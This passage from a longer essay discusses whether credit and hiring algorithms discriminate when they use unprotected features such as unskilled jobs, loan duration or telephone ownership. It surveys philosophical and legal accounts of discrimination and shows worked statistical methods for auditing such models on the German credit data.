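The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson rejects the salience test. As Wachter reports, he thinks it isn't up to a culture to decide what counts as disrespecting someone, so an employer who hires by eye colour discriminates even if nobody else cares about eye colour. He leaves open whether this is always wrong. He also points to a US statute that bars employers and health insurers from discriminating based on genetic information, even though people with a genetic risk of disease were not a traditionally stigmatised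 group.

Defenders of the short list can answer that legislators may restrict a feature for good reasons without calling its use discrimination, as several US states do with occupation in car insurance. That is a fair answer, but it means an auditor can't assume a feature is harmless just because it isn't on the list.

### When an unprotected feature matters only as a proxy

People who accept the short list of protected features can still object to the penalty for unskilled work if such work is a proxy for a feature on the list. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst's *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) is a standard statement of this problem. In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020), Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz use the term "proxy discrimination" only when a neutral feature is useful to the decision-maker at least partly because it correlates with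 a protected attribute.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 customers from each of two ethnic groups, A and B. The default rate is 10% in group A and 20% in group B, regardless of job. Group A has 300 people in unskilled jobs, and group B has 600.

| Job | Customers (A + B) | Defaults (A + B) | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled | 300 + 600 | 30 + 120 | 16.7% |
| Skilled | 700 + 400 | 70 + 80 | 13.6% |

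A model without access to ethnicity will learn to give unskilled workers lower scores, even though job makes no difference to repayment within either group. This is proxy discrimination in Prince and Schwarcz's sense. If unskilled workers in both groups defaulted at 20% and skilled workers at 10%, the model would still penalize group B more often, but job's usefulness as a predictor would no longer depend on its link to ethnicity.

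Deborah Hellman, a US law professor, might object even then. If group B has more unskilled workers because schools used to discriminate against its members, she thinks a lender that penalises those workers for lacking skills compounds the earlier injustice, even if the lender had no part in it. Larry Alexander, another legal theorist, thinks it is unreasonable to make individual decision-makers make up for injustices they didn't cause, and would leave that to reparations.

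The proxy view has an odd consequence for the cleaner. If the two ethnic groups came to have the same rates of unskilled work and of default, the penalty would stop being a proxy for ethnicity, but she would still lose the same points for the same job. Supporters of the proxy view can reply that her complaint would then be about poverty or inaccurate prediction, and that "discrimination" is the wrong word for it. They may be right about the word, but she would still be refused the loan, whatever her complaint is called.

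European Futures' *Algorithmic discrimination in Europe* points out that EU law also hasn't settled how closely a feature must track a protected attribute for its use to count as discrimination. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice refused to treat an applicant's country of birth as a proxy for his ethnicity. By that standard, having an unskilled job is unlikely to count as a proxy either.

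Experts disagree about how often the groups that algorithms create overlap with protected ones. Wachter thinks such overlap is rare, whereas Barocas and Karen Levy expect many newly identified groups to overlap closely with traditional ones. This is a factual dispute, and the answer could differ between lenders. For example, loan duration might be a proxy for sex at a lender whose female borrowers earn less and need longer to repay, but be unrelated to sex at another lender.

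### Irrelevant inputs and arbitrary decisions

Lay auditors' most common objection was that a feature was irrelevant. Some philosophers agree that holding any trait against a person can be discriminatory if the trait is irrelevant to the decision-maker's purpose. A restaurant owner who wants to make money has no more reason to turn away Scorpios than to turn away customers of a particular race.

Discrimination is not the same as relying on an irrelevant feature, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows with two examples. An employer who picks between candidates by flipping a coin relies on something irrelevant without discriminating against anyone. And if a restaurant's customers are racist, a waiter's race is relevant to its profits, but refusing to hire him because of it is still discrimination.

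Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, go further and argue that a single arbitrary decision by a lender or private employer normally wrongs nobody. They imagine a manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces. The most plausible meaning of "arbitrary" is that the decision doesn't serve the decision-maker's own aims. It could also mean that no rule governs the decision, but an algorithm is a rule. Or it could mean unpredictable, but an employer owes applicants predictability only in special cases, such as when it has announced its criteria and applicants have relied on them.

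A lender that wants profit but rejects good borrowers because they have no telephone is arbitrary in this sense. But an applicant who objects to this is in effect claiming that the lender owes her a duty to pursue its own profits efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no reason to believe in such a duty. They don't think the principle of treating like cases alike helps her either. People are alike only in relation to some purpose, so her complaint is again that the lender serves its purpose badly.

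Creel and Hellman reach a different conclusion when many employers or lenders make the same mistake. More than a third of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies, used the same screening provider, HireVue. Even models from different providers may misjudge the same people if developers train them on the same data. Someone could then lose access to most jobs or loans because of one quirk in the data. They think the wrong is the widespread exclusion, and that arbitrariness matters only because such exclusion needs a justification and a pointless rule has none. An accurate rule has some justification, but profit may not be a good enough reason to shut a person out of nearly the whole market.

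One proposed remedy is for employers to choose between screening models at random. Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified, and two models each wrongly reject one of them. The first rejects Juan and the second rejects Alice. If every employer uses the first model, Juan never gets an interview. If each employer picks one of the two at random, the chance that five employers all reject him is about 3%. The employers lose nothing, because both models are equally accurate.

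Under this argument, the cleaner has a complaint only if most lenders penalise unskilled work. Randomising between models might not help her, because all the accurate ones could use her job as a feature. The man who wants a 48-month loan is better off if he can afford a shorter one, because he can avoid the penalty by asking for it. Neither feature is arbitrary in Creel and Hellman's sense, because both predict default.

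Creel and Hellman's case against a duty to avoid pointless rules has a gap. They accept that a lender should weigh applicants' interests against its own. But a pointless rule brings the lender no benefit, so giving applicants' interests any weight at all should be enough to rule it out. With jobs, they could reasonably reply that if three people want one post, a silly rule changes who gets it but not how many people miss out. That reply doesn't work for loans, because a lender that refuses a good borrower because of a telephone doesn't have to approve somebody else instead. The gap is narrow, though, because Creel and Hellman judge arbitrariness by the evidence available to the lender, so a lender with good evidence for a feature doesn't act arbitrarily even if the feature turns out to be useless.

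### The case for protecting socio-economic status

The most direct way to help the cleaner would be to add class to the legal list. *The Poverty Discrimination Puzzle* (Steuwer and Lippert-Rasmussen, 2024) begins with a doctor who is brusque with a patient in a scruffy leather jacket. When he mentions that he is a university professor, she takes another look at his file. Steuwer and Lippert-Rasmussen argue that the usual reasons for banning race and sex discrimination also apply to this kind of treatment.

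Discrimination may be wrong when it unjustly gives some people an inferior status, an idea Moreau discusses in *Discrimination and Subordination*. Steuwer and Lippert-Rasmussen reply that the poor also have an inferior status. Stereotypes present them as lazy, and class has its own slurs, such as "chav" in Britain. Hellman focuses on what an act expresses. On her account, discrimination demeans people when someone with power over them treats them as having lower moral worth. Interviewers at some Indian firms ask graduates about their family background and look for signs of class as well as caste, signalling to qualified applicants that they don't belong.

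Other accounts appeal to freedom. For Khaitan, lasting disadvantage deprives people of opportunities and self-respect, and poverty plainly does this. Moreau argues that people should be able to make choices without having to treat their race or sex as a drawback. A working-class student deciding whether to go to university may similarly have to consider how others will react to their accent.

An obvious difficulty with banning discrimination against poor people is that a shop disadvantages them because they are poor when it refuses to give them a free television, and nobody wants to ban that. Steuwer and Lippert-Rasmussen reply that their concern is with how others treat people of lower status, not with what those people can afford. Poverty need not lead to worse treatment by others, at least in theory. They cite the philosopher Jiwei Ci's claim that material deprivation carried no stigma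 in Maoist China.

Lenders, however, mainly need to know what people can afford. If a cleaner's job lowers her score only because it indicates a low or unstable income, the lender can say that it is measuring her ability to pay. This defence is much weaker if she scores lower than an office clerk with the same income, savings, debts and job security. The lender would then have to explain what else her job reveals, and an answer such as "people like that are unreliable" is the kind of stereotype that worries Steuwer and Lippert-Rasmussen.

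A penalty for long loans isn't directly based on class, but it probably affects poorer borrowers more. Someone who can spare only €120 a month needs about 42 months to repay €5,000, even without interest. If the law banned indirect class discrimination, the lender would have to justify the penalty.

Such a ban would reach far beyond lending, which is the puzzle in the paper's title. Steuwer and Lippert-Rasmussen find it highly plausible that if the law should ban direct discrimination on some ground, it should also ban indirect discrimination on that ground. But many ordinary policies disadvantage the poor. When US states declined to expand Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, they left poor citizens without cover, although the federal government would have paid at least 90% of the cost. Most people see that as a political choice about spending, not discrimination.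 Steuwer and Lippert-Rasmussen don't claim to resolve this tension. A legislator could avoid it by banning only direct class discrimination, which would help the cleaner but not the man with the long loan.

Anyone who adds class to the list of protected features must also decide whether to protect the better-off. Laborde (2024), in *Structural inequality and the protectorate of discrimination law*, asks whether the law should protect dominant and dominated groups equally. If it should, a manager could challenge a model that lowers managers' scores, but if the law's purpose is to end group disadvantage, only people in disadvantaged groups, such as cleaners, could bring a claim.

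### Groups that no list foresees

Adding protected grounds one at a time won't keep up with software that can sort people by anything it records. Wachter calls the resulting categories "algorithmic groups". Some are easy to understand, such as dog owners or people who apply for jobs using a particular web browser, while others have no name, such as people with similar patterns of mouse movement. Dutch insurers have charged some customers more because their house number included a letter, and some lenders have looked at how fast applicants scroll through a website.

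Wachter argues that the traditional reasons for protecting a group rarely apply to algorithmic groups. Dog owners, for example, have no history of oppression, and owning a dog is neither an inborn trait nor a fundamental choice like religion. Many algorithmic groups are also short-lived, so their members may never suffer the lasting disadvantage that Khaitan requires. She also does not think a ban on irrelevant features would help. If liking the colour green correlates with repaying loans, a lender can call it relevant, and software that searches enough data will find a correlation for almost anything.

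Her own theory begins with why people want to know the criteria for a loan or a job. They want to plan their lives, for instance by saving for a deposit or getting a qualification. A good criterion should therefore be stable, transparent and ethically acceptable, and it should have a proven or at least intuitive link to the decision. An algorithm can break this connection between effort and reward even when it uses features that people could in principle change. Wachter calls this "artificial immutability" and gives five sources of it:

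- **Opacity.** The applicant doesn't know that the feature counts.
- **Vagueness.** The lender says that "online behaviour" counts but not which behaviour is good.
- **Instability.** The model changes before the applicant can adapt to it.
- **Involuntariness and invisibility.** The software records things people can't control or don't notice, such as eye movements.
- **Lack of a social concept.** The group means nothing to a human being, so nobody can try to join or leave it.

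A lender can make a person's job or loan duration artificially immutable by hiding how it uses them, although the theory was not designed for such familiar and fairly stable features. If the man knew that 36 months would get him approved, he might borrow less. Disclosure would help the cleaner less, because at 58 and without qualifications she may have no realistic way to change her job. Using her job may therefore conflict with Wachter's general principle that decisions should depend on things within a person's control.

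That principle can't be absolute, because pilots need good eyesight and universities select for intelligence. Wachter allows such exceptions where the feature is clearly linked to the decision, and leaves justification to be decided case by case. But lenders and their critics disagree mainly about justification, and her theory is better at identifying which features need it than at showing which ones a lender can justify. Creel and Hellman also deny that the value of planning entitles anyone to a rule they can understand, though they agree that explanations help applicants improve their chances and correct mistakes.

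Applicants' control over a feature can also be a drawback for the lender. If applicants learn that typing in capital letters lowers their score, they will stop doing it without becoming any more likely to repay. A lender can therefore have an honest reason to keep its criteria secret, although a feature that becomes useless once people know about it was probably a poor measure of creditworthiness to begin with.

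Open lists of protected features are another response to new groups. Gerards (2022) describes "emergent discrimination", new patterns of disadvantage based on features that EU law doesn't protect, such as socio-economic status or body norms. She also criticises EU law for its limited openness. With an open list, someone sorted by house number could bring a claim without waiting for legislators to add house numbers.

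Even with an open list, the claimant would still have to discover that the house number affected the decision. An open list could also add to the vagueness that *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) already finds in the ban on indirect discrimination. Zuiderveen Borgesius suggests rules for particular sectors. A rule for lending could explicitly cover loan duration, and no one would have to decide whether people with long loans form a group.

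### Where the verdicts differ

| Argument | Unskilled job | Long loan duration |
|---|---|---|
| Short list of salient groups | Suspect only if class counts as salient | Not discrimination |
| Proxies | Depends on its link with ethnicity, sex and so on | Depends on the same links |
| Widespread exclusion | Suspect if most lenders penalise it | Less serious if the borrower can afford a shorter loan |
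| Socio-economic status | Suspect unless it only measures ability to pay | At most indirect discrimination |
| Artificial immutability | Suspect if hidden or beyond her control | Suspect mainly if hidden |

The verdicts differ because the arguments rest on different views of what makes a decision wrong. A supporter of the proxy view needs data on ethnicity to judge the cleaner's case, while Creel and Hellman would want to know how many other lenders use the same feature.

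None of the arguments treats accuracy as a complete defence. For the borrower who can spare €120 a month, loan duration predicts default, but his income is too low for him to shorten the loan without borrowing less. No major discrimination statute lists loan duration. These facts are compatible because the first describes a pattern in past loans, the second describes one person's options, and the third reflects a decision by legislators. A feature can easily be predictive because it is outside people's control, since poverty both restricts their choices and makes loans harder to repay.

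Luck egalitarians will put this borrower's position down to bad luck and call it unfair, but that doesn't mean the lender must fix it. If the lender ignores loan duration, it will either lose money or charge other borrowers more, and some of them will be poor too. Much of the practical disagreement about predictive features is about who should pay. Moreau thinks that people owe each other certain freedoms even if they lose business as a result, while Alexander would put the cost on society as a whole.

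### Public opinion and moral justification

Surveys can't settle these arguments, because majorities can be wrong, as past majorities that approved of racial segregation were. Kiviat's respondents disliked lenders' use of grocery purchases almost as much as their use of race, but that doesn't show that the two are equally wrong. The loan amount could likewise be harmful even though nobody in the 2026 audit study chose it.

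Philosophers use ordinary moral intuitions as evidence when they test a theory of discrimination, but the law may have shaped those intuitions. If people object more strongly to race than to occupation partly because only race is on the legal list, their reaction is weak evidence for leaving occupation off it. Dinur (2022), in *Can Normative Accounts of Discrimination Be Guided by Anti-discrimination Law?*, raises a similar doubt about scholars, criticising Moreau for taking the main features of the law as a guide to what is morally wrong.

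Public attitudes can also matter as facts about a society. Whether a group is socially salient depends on how people treat its members. Hellman argues that whether an act demeans someone depends on what the act means in their culture. A survey that found widespread contempt for cleaners would therefore strengthen the case for protecting them, even if the same respondents saw nothing wrong with the penalty.

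## What an audit finds when it tests unprotected features

Whoever is right about the cleaner, an auditor must first find out how the model treats people like her. An example screen from the audit tool that Luo and colleagues built for their 2026 study shows enough figures to do this for one unprotected feature, time in employment. A conventional audit would use the same figures only to compare men with women.

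### Two comparisons of the same 200 people

The model rated 170 of the 200 test applicants as good risks. Treat a good rating as an approval, and compare the approval rates first by gender and then by time in employment:

| Comparison | Approval rates | Difference | Ratio | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 124 of 145 (85.5%) and 46 of 55 (83.6%) | 1.9 points | 0.98 | −9.5 to 13.2 points |
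| Over 4 years in work, and under 1 year or unemployed | 88 of 96 (91.7%) and 33 of 43 (76.7%) | 14.9 points | 0.84 | 1.1 to 28.7 points |

The gap between people with long and short work histories is about eight times the gap between men and women. The ratio for time in employment is 0.84, which still passes the 80% convention, so an auditor who used only that convention would clear the model on both features. An auditor who allowed a difference of 10 points would fail it on time in employment, as would one who allowed 5 points, which is closer to the limits Luo's participants set, though mostly for other metrics.

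These verdicts are shaky because 200 people is a small sample. The last column of the table gives 95% confidence intervals, ranges calculated so that they would contain the true gap in about 95 of every 100 samples. For approval rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ in groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ people, the usual approximation is

$$(p_1-p_2)\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}.$$

The true gap for time in employment could be very small or very large. A similar calculation puts the ratio between 0.70 and just under 1, so the data can't show whether the model would meet the 80% convention for applicants in general. The gender result doesn't rule out a gap either, since the interval includes a 13-point gap in favour of men.

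Comparing only the best and worst of three bands also exaggerates the gap a little, because some band will always come out lowest by chance. Luo's tool does this too, reporting the largest difference between any two groups when a feature has several. A chi-squared test avoids the problem by comparing all three bands at once. It gives a p-value of 0.035, meaning that if the true approval rates were equal, chance would produce differences at least this large about 3.5% of the time. For gender the p-value is 0.74.

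Within the bands, as the earlier table of these figures showed, women do about as well as men or better. Taking women's approval rate minus men's in each band, and weighting it by the number of applicants there, gives

$$\frac{96(2.0)+61(-0.5)+43(6.1)}{200}\approx 2.1.$$

So a gap of 1.9 points against women becomes a gap of 2.1 points in their favour. Neither gap is distinguishable from zero. The gender column in the German data also groups single men with women, so these figures illustrate the arithmetic but are weak evidence of how the model treats women.

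### Whether the gap has a good reason

A 15-point gap on time in employment doesn't prove that the model is unfair, because people with short work histories may be worse risks. Suppose that 75 of the 96 people in the top band would repay, but only 26 of the 43 in the bottom band. A model that never made a mistake would approve 78% of the first group and 60% of the second. The ratio of those rates is 0.77, which fails the 80% convention that the real model passes. Comparing approval rates is therefore an easy way to find features that deserve a closer look, but it can't reliably show whether the model is fair.

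The most useful next step is to look only at people who repaid. With the same invented repayment figures, the real model's approvals could hide two quite different situations:

| | Over 4 years | Under 1 year or unemployed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants approved | 88 of 96 (92%) | 33 of 43 (77%) | 15 points |
| Good payers approved, case A | 73 of 75 (97%) | 25 of 26 (96%) | 1 point |
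| Good payers approved, case B | 73 of 75 (97%) | 20 of 26 (77%) | 20 points |

In case A, nearly everyone who would repay gets a loan, whatever their work history. In case B, the model turns away almost a quarter of the people in the bottom band who would repay. A bank could reasonably defend case A but would struggle to defend case B. To tell the cases apart, the bank needs to know whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could estimate this by approving a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off.

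The auditor can also retrain the model without the feature and measure how much accuracy falls on people who were not in the training data. If accuracy does not fall, the lender has little reason to keep a feature that people object to. But accuracy may also hold steady because other inputs, such as savings, carry the same information, and then removing the feature will barely change who gets a loan.

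The gap also persists among men and women separately. The model approved 91% of men in the top band and 74% in the bottom band, compared with 93% and 80% of women. If time in employment mattered only because it was linked to gender, the gap would have disappeared within each group. The gap is statistically significant among men (p ≈ 0.03) but not among women, of whom there are only 35 in the two bands.

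### How holding a feature constant can hide bias

Comparing only similar applicants can make a biased rule look perfectly fair. In the earlier example, a lender approves only people with over four years in work, a rule that 56% of the men and 27% of the women would pass. When time in employment is held constant, the lender approves all the men and women in the top band and nobody in the others. The rule therefore satisfies conditional statistical parity exactly, despite an overall gap of 29 points.

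This will happen with any rule that depends only on the feature held constant. If $\hat{Y}=g(L)$ for some function $g$, then

$$P(\hat{Y}=1\mid G=w,L=l)=P(\hat{Y}=1\mid G=m,L=l)$$

for every value $l$ that occurs in both groups, however strongly $L$ is linked to gender. The test can't detect bias that works through $L$, because it has assumed that $L$ is a proper ground for the decision. An auditor who suspects a feature shouldn't hold it constant without also reporting the overall gap.

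Conditioning can harm the protected group in another way. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* gives the example of car insurance, where women have fewer severe accidents than men with the same driving history. If the insurer must charge men and women with the same history the same price, women pay more than their risk justifies. The paper favors metrics that account for the actual outcome in such cases.

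The researchers also avoided choosing by hand which features to hold constant. They used a clustering algorithm to sort borrowers into two classes of similar people, then compared men and women within each class. With this method, the auditor doesn't have to argue about which features are legitimate, but the question remains unresolved because the algorithm may have used a suspect feature to form the classes.

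### The cost of testing everything

An auditor who tests all 20 features in the German data will probably raise a false alarm. Suppose the model is fair on every feature, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a gap. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64.$$

Real features overlap, so the exact chance will differ, but the auditor should still expect one false alarm on average.

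The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the auditor would ignore any p-value above 0.0025, so the gap on time in employment, at 0.035, would no longer be significant. At the same approval rates, the auditor would need about 360 test applicants for the gap to meet the stricter threshold. The correction protects the lender from false alarms, but it makes real problems harder to find unless the auditor collects more data.

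*The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* tested six models for gender bias on six fairness metrics. When the models could use gender as an input, 18 of the 36 tests found a significant gap. Without gender as an input, two tests found a gap, and chance alone would produce 1.8 on average. Both results came from the same neural network, with p-values of 0.0067 and 0.0048, and neither would be significant after correcting for 36 tests. The network may still be unfair, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

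Testing combinations of features makes the problem much worse. Two genders, two age groups, two categories of foreign worker status, three bands of time in employment, four job levels and three kinds of housing make 288 groups, which is more than the number of people in the test set. An auditor who checks only pairs of features still has 190 pairs to test.

An auditor who can choose the bands has more ways to find a gap. Merging the middle and bottom bands of time in employment reduces the gap from 14.9 to 12.8 points, but lowers the p-value from 0.035 to 0.011 because the comparison involves more people. In the follow-up study by Luo and colleagues, participants could define their own groups for any feature. This is a good way to learn which groups people worry about, but someone who tries several groupings and reports the most striking one will mislead readers.

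Applying all eight ready-made metrics in Luo's tool to 20 features takes 160 tests, and some of these metrics conflict. The known impossibility results concern the true rates, so a model can pass tests of several incompatible criteria because the sample is too small to detect the failures. Narrowing the gap on one feature can also widen the gap on another. In the Dutch student-grant formula, for example, removing the age gap alone would probably have widened the disparity by migration background.

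The best safeguard is to decide which features, bands and metrics count before seeing any results. An auditor can still explore everything else, as long as they retest anything suspicious on new data.

### Finding badly treated groups without a list

Clustering lets an auditor look for badly treated groups without specifying them in advance. One version starts with everyone in a single group and splits it into smaller groups of people with similar features. It then compares how often the model gives each group a bad outcome, and keeps splitting where the results differ most. Finally, the auditor identifies the features that people in the worst-treated group share.

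Holstege and colleagues applied this approach to the DUO formula without using any data on students' origins, and it picked out vocational students who lived near their parents. The researchers have released the method as a Python package and as a web tool for people without technical training.

The DUO formula was an easy case because it had only three inputs, and anyone who had seen it could have predicted what the worst cluster would look like. Clustering should be more useful for a model with hundreds of inputs, which is too complex for anyone to read, but "similar" is also hard to define for such a model. The auditor has to decide how many months of loan duration count as much as a change of job, and a different answer can produce different clusters.

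The method also exaggerates disparities because it searches for the worst-treated group. Suppose a model refuses 15% of applicants at random, and the auditor examines 20 clusters of 40 people. The highest refusal rate in any cluster will typically be about 25%, by chance alone. To find out whether a cluster is really treated worse, the auditor has to apply the same cluster definition to people whose records weren't used in the search.

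Even a genuine cluster needs further investigation before it can be called bias. For example, people with a history of missed payments will probably form a cluster in any credit model, and most auditors will find that acceptable.

### Tracing a gap back to particular inputs

Once an audit has found a gap, the lender will want to know which inputs produce it. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* proposes a simple method that works on any model. Choose a feature, give every applicant the same value for it, leave the rest of their records alone and run the model again. Then repeat the fairness test. If $a$ is the common value and $x_i$ is the rest of applicant $i$'s record, the new test statistic is

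$$F(a)=h\big(f(a,x_1),\dots,f(a,x_n)\big),$$

where $f$ is the model and $h$ calculates the statistic from its decisions and the applicants' genders (and, for some metrics, whether they repaid). The researchers call a feature a "candidate variable" if some value of $a$ makes a significant gap insignificant.

The researchers tried this on a decision tree trained on the German data without gender. An earlier tree had passed every test. This one differed only in the range of settings searched during tuning, yet it failed four of the six fairness tests at the 5% level, with a p-value of 0.022 for demographic parity. Six of its 14 features were candidates: loan duration, loan purpose, telephone, credit history, savings and current account. The first three are among the unprotected features that lay auditors picked out, although they were mostly not thinking about gender.

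For each feature, the researchers then compared retraining the tree without it to keeping the tree and giving everyone the same value. Accuracy here is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen bad one. The original tree's accuracy was 0.839. Where the researchers tried several shared values, the table shows the one that preserved the most accuracy.

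| Feature | Retrained without it: accuracy | Gender gap, p-value | Same value for everyone: accuracy | Gender gap, p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 0.838 | 0.10 | 0.833 | 0.52 |
| Credit history | 0.834 | 0.046 | 0.810 | 0.36 |
| Loan duration | 0.802 | 0.65 | 0.741 | 0.43 |
| Loan purpose | 0.780 | 0.026 | 0.822 | 0.09 |
| Savings | 0.713 | 0.033 | 0.821 | 0.52 |
| Current account | 0.673 | 0.99 | 0.742 | 0.07 |

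The telephone result supports critics of using that feature, because dropping it barely reduced this tree's accuracy and left the gender gap no longer statistically significant. Removing loan duration, which was more useful to the lender, reduced accuracy more. Retraining without purpose, savings or credit history left a significant gap, probably because the new tree used other features in place of the missing one.

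Giving everyone the same value for a feature has the same effect as ignoring it, so the model will pass a flip test on that feature perfectly. It can also save money. The researchers calculated a cost that gives approving bad borrowers twice the weight of refusing good ones. Treating every loan as if it had the same purpose (the code usually read as "new car") cut this cost by 8.7%. Across all the fixes they tried, however, the cost rose by 11.5% to 14.5% on average, depending on the weights.

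The table supports only tentative conclusions. The researchers trained and tested the tree on the same 1,000 records, which overstates its accuracy, and the gender column in those records is faulty. They also searched through features and values until the alarm stopped, which can happen by chance, just as a false alarm can. Of 891 versions of the tree with other tuning settings, they kept 33 that failed the demographic parity test and had acceptable accuracy. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 45 of 891 fair models. This comparison is rough, because the accuracy condition excluded some versions and trees trained on the same people tend to fail together, but chance could still have produced the original gap.

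A larger dataset gave a similar result with different features. One model had a significant gender gap when tested on 8,575 Taiwanese credit-card customers who were not in its training data. Giving every customer the same value for their previous payment removed the gap and lowered accuracy only from 0.770 to 0.767.

An auditor could use the same method on a gap between skilled and unskilled workers. Setting everyone's job to the same value would show how much of the gap comes from the job feature itself and how much comes from savings, current account and the other inputs that tend to go with it. A cleaner could most easily object to the part that comes from the job feature.

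### Letting the public choose the inputs

Lay people could also help decide what goes into the model in the first place. Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, asked MTurk workers which features they considered fair to use, and then selected features accordingly. Their basic measure is the share of people who accept every feature in the model:

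$$\frac{\left|\bigcap_{f\in F}U_f\right|}{|U|}$$

Here $U$ is everyone surveyed, $F$ is the set of features in the model, and $U_f$ is the group of people who consider feature $f$ fair to use.

Adding a feature can never raise this share, and a model with no features scores 100%, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. The researchers' algorithm looks for the best compromise between the two. It uses the fact that a second unpopular feature lowers the share less if the people who dislike it have already rejected the model because of the first. In tests on two real datasets, choosing features this way reduced outcome fairness only slightly, but some loss of accuracy was unavoidable.

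A measure that requires each person to accept every feature a model uses is extremely hard to satisfy when people object to different features. If each participant in Luo's 2026 audit study refused to let the bank use any feature they had selected, a model with all 20 features would score zero, because all 26 participants selected at least one. Removing the four most popular choices (gender, foreign worker, age and telephone) would satisfy only four people. Removing dependents and loan purpose as well would bring the total to seven. A model that satisfied everyone could use only the loan amount. Most participants wanted to test these features and not necessarily to ban them, so the true figures would be higher, but any such measure will have this problem.

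A vote on inputs also doesn't account for how the model uses them, an objection that *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) raises to the 2018 measure. Voters might all approve of savings as an input and still be appalled to learn that the model lowers the scores of people with large savings. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that there are still few ways to train a model whose process is fair in this wider sense.

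Belitz, Jiang and Bosch, in *Automating Procedurally Fair Feature Selection in Machine Learning*, leave the public out and choose features that maximise

$$\text{accuracy}-\text{weight}\times\text{unfairness}.$$

Suppose that adding loan purpose raises accuracy from 0.80 to 0.82 but widens a gender gap from 0.03 to 0.06. If the gap has a weight of 1, the total score, accuracy minus the weighted gap, falls from 0.77 to 0.76 and the method excludes the feature, but with a weight of 0.5 the score rises from 0.785 to 0.79 and the method includes it. The method is quick and consistent, but somebody still has to pick the weight. It also needs a protected group to calculate unfairness, so it can't account for the complaint that a telephone has nothing to do with repaying a loan.

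### What credit and hiring auditors could change

An auditor can learn a lot from testing unprotected features without treating them all like race or sex. The right test and the evidence the lender or employer should have to produce both depend on the objection to using a feature.

| Feature | Justification to ask for | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone, time at present address | Accuracy lost without it | Flip test |
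| Job, time in employment | What it adds to income, savings and debts | Approval rates among people who repaid |
| Loan purpose, loan duration | Default rates from the lender's own loans | Accuracy lost, then approval rates among people who repaid |
| Savings, credit history | Usually obvious | Approval rates among people who repaid |
| Gaps between jobs, university, postcode | Evidence about performance in the job | Flip test, then a follow-up of people hired |
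| CV layout | Hard to imagine one | Flip test with almost no tolerance |

Past recruitment decisions are not enough to justify using a feature in hiring, because they may only show that earlier recruiters disliked the same feature. Following up the people hired gives better evidence, but the employer never sees how the rejected candidates would have done. New York City's required audit covers none of the hiring features in the table, so an employer there would have to test them voluntarily. This is reasonable to expect, because a flip test on a CV takes little effort.

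For credit, time in employment and job seem the best features to add to an audit. They are familiar signs of disadvantage, lenders already hold the data, and an audit that treats them as legitimate grounds for comparison could easily miss a gap. The telephone feature should be added too, mainly because the right fix may be to delete it. A lender has nothing to gain from defending the feature if it can't show that deleting it would reduce accuracy.

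Auditors could also intervene earlier, while someone is building the model. In *Eliciting Fairness via Micro-Ethics Embedded Interfaces for Machine Learning Workflows*, Li and Toxtli-Hernández (2026) gave people ten minutes to build the most accurate mortgage-approval model they could. Half saw a warning if they selected race, gender or ethnicity as an input, and later a chart of how well the model recognised good applicants in each group. This half used an average of 1.12 of the three features, while people who saw neither the warning nor the chart used 2.35. The largest gap between groups in equal opportunity averaged 4.7 points in the first half's models and 14.2 in the others.

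That is a big difference for such a small change, but only 34 people remained in the analysis after the researchers excluded 14. The experiment also can't separate the warning's effect from the chart's, and the warning covered only familiar attributes. Warnings about every feature that somebody dislikes would probably lead people to ignore them. A short request to explain why the model needs the telephone feature might work better.

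Participants will disagree about which features to test and how. Luo and colleagues suggest that an auditor could adopt the most popular pairings of feature and metric, with the most common threshold for each. But even a popular pairing may have little support. In their study, the flip test on the telephone feature was one of the most popular, and only six of the 26 participants chose it. Luo and colleagues also warn that a popular choice may reflect a prejudice that most people share. Participants could negotiate instead, but negotiation is difficult to organise on a large scale and may end in deadlock. Methods that try to satisfy everyone at once are at an early stage.

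A lower threshold for testing a feature than for banning it would ease some of the disagreement. For example, an auditor might test any feature that at least a third of a panel selects, and test protected attributes regardless of the panel's choices. In the 2026 study, this rule would have produced a list of eight features: gender, foreign worker, age, telephone, dependents, loan purpose, time at present address and job. Loan duration and housing would not have qualified. Testing eight features is manageable, although each would need a p-value below about 0.006 after a Bonferroni correction, and the panel would have to include more people who do unskilled work.

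The auditor should decide how large a sample the audit needs and whether a gap is statistically reliable, because the panel is less well placed to judge. The lender should have to supply the evidence for using a feature, but a regulator or another outside body should decide whether that evidence is good enough, because the lender has an interest in the answer. If some panel members want the lender to ignore loan purpose and others want it to favour business loans, the auditor can still publish the approval and error rates for each purpose. The lender would then have to defend its choice to both sides.
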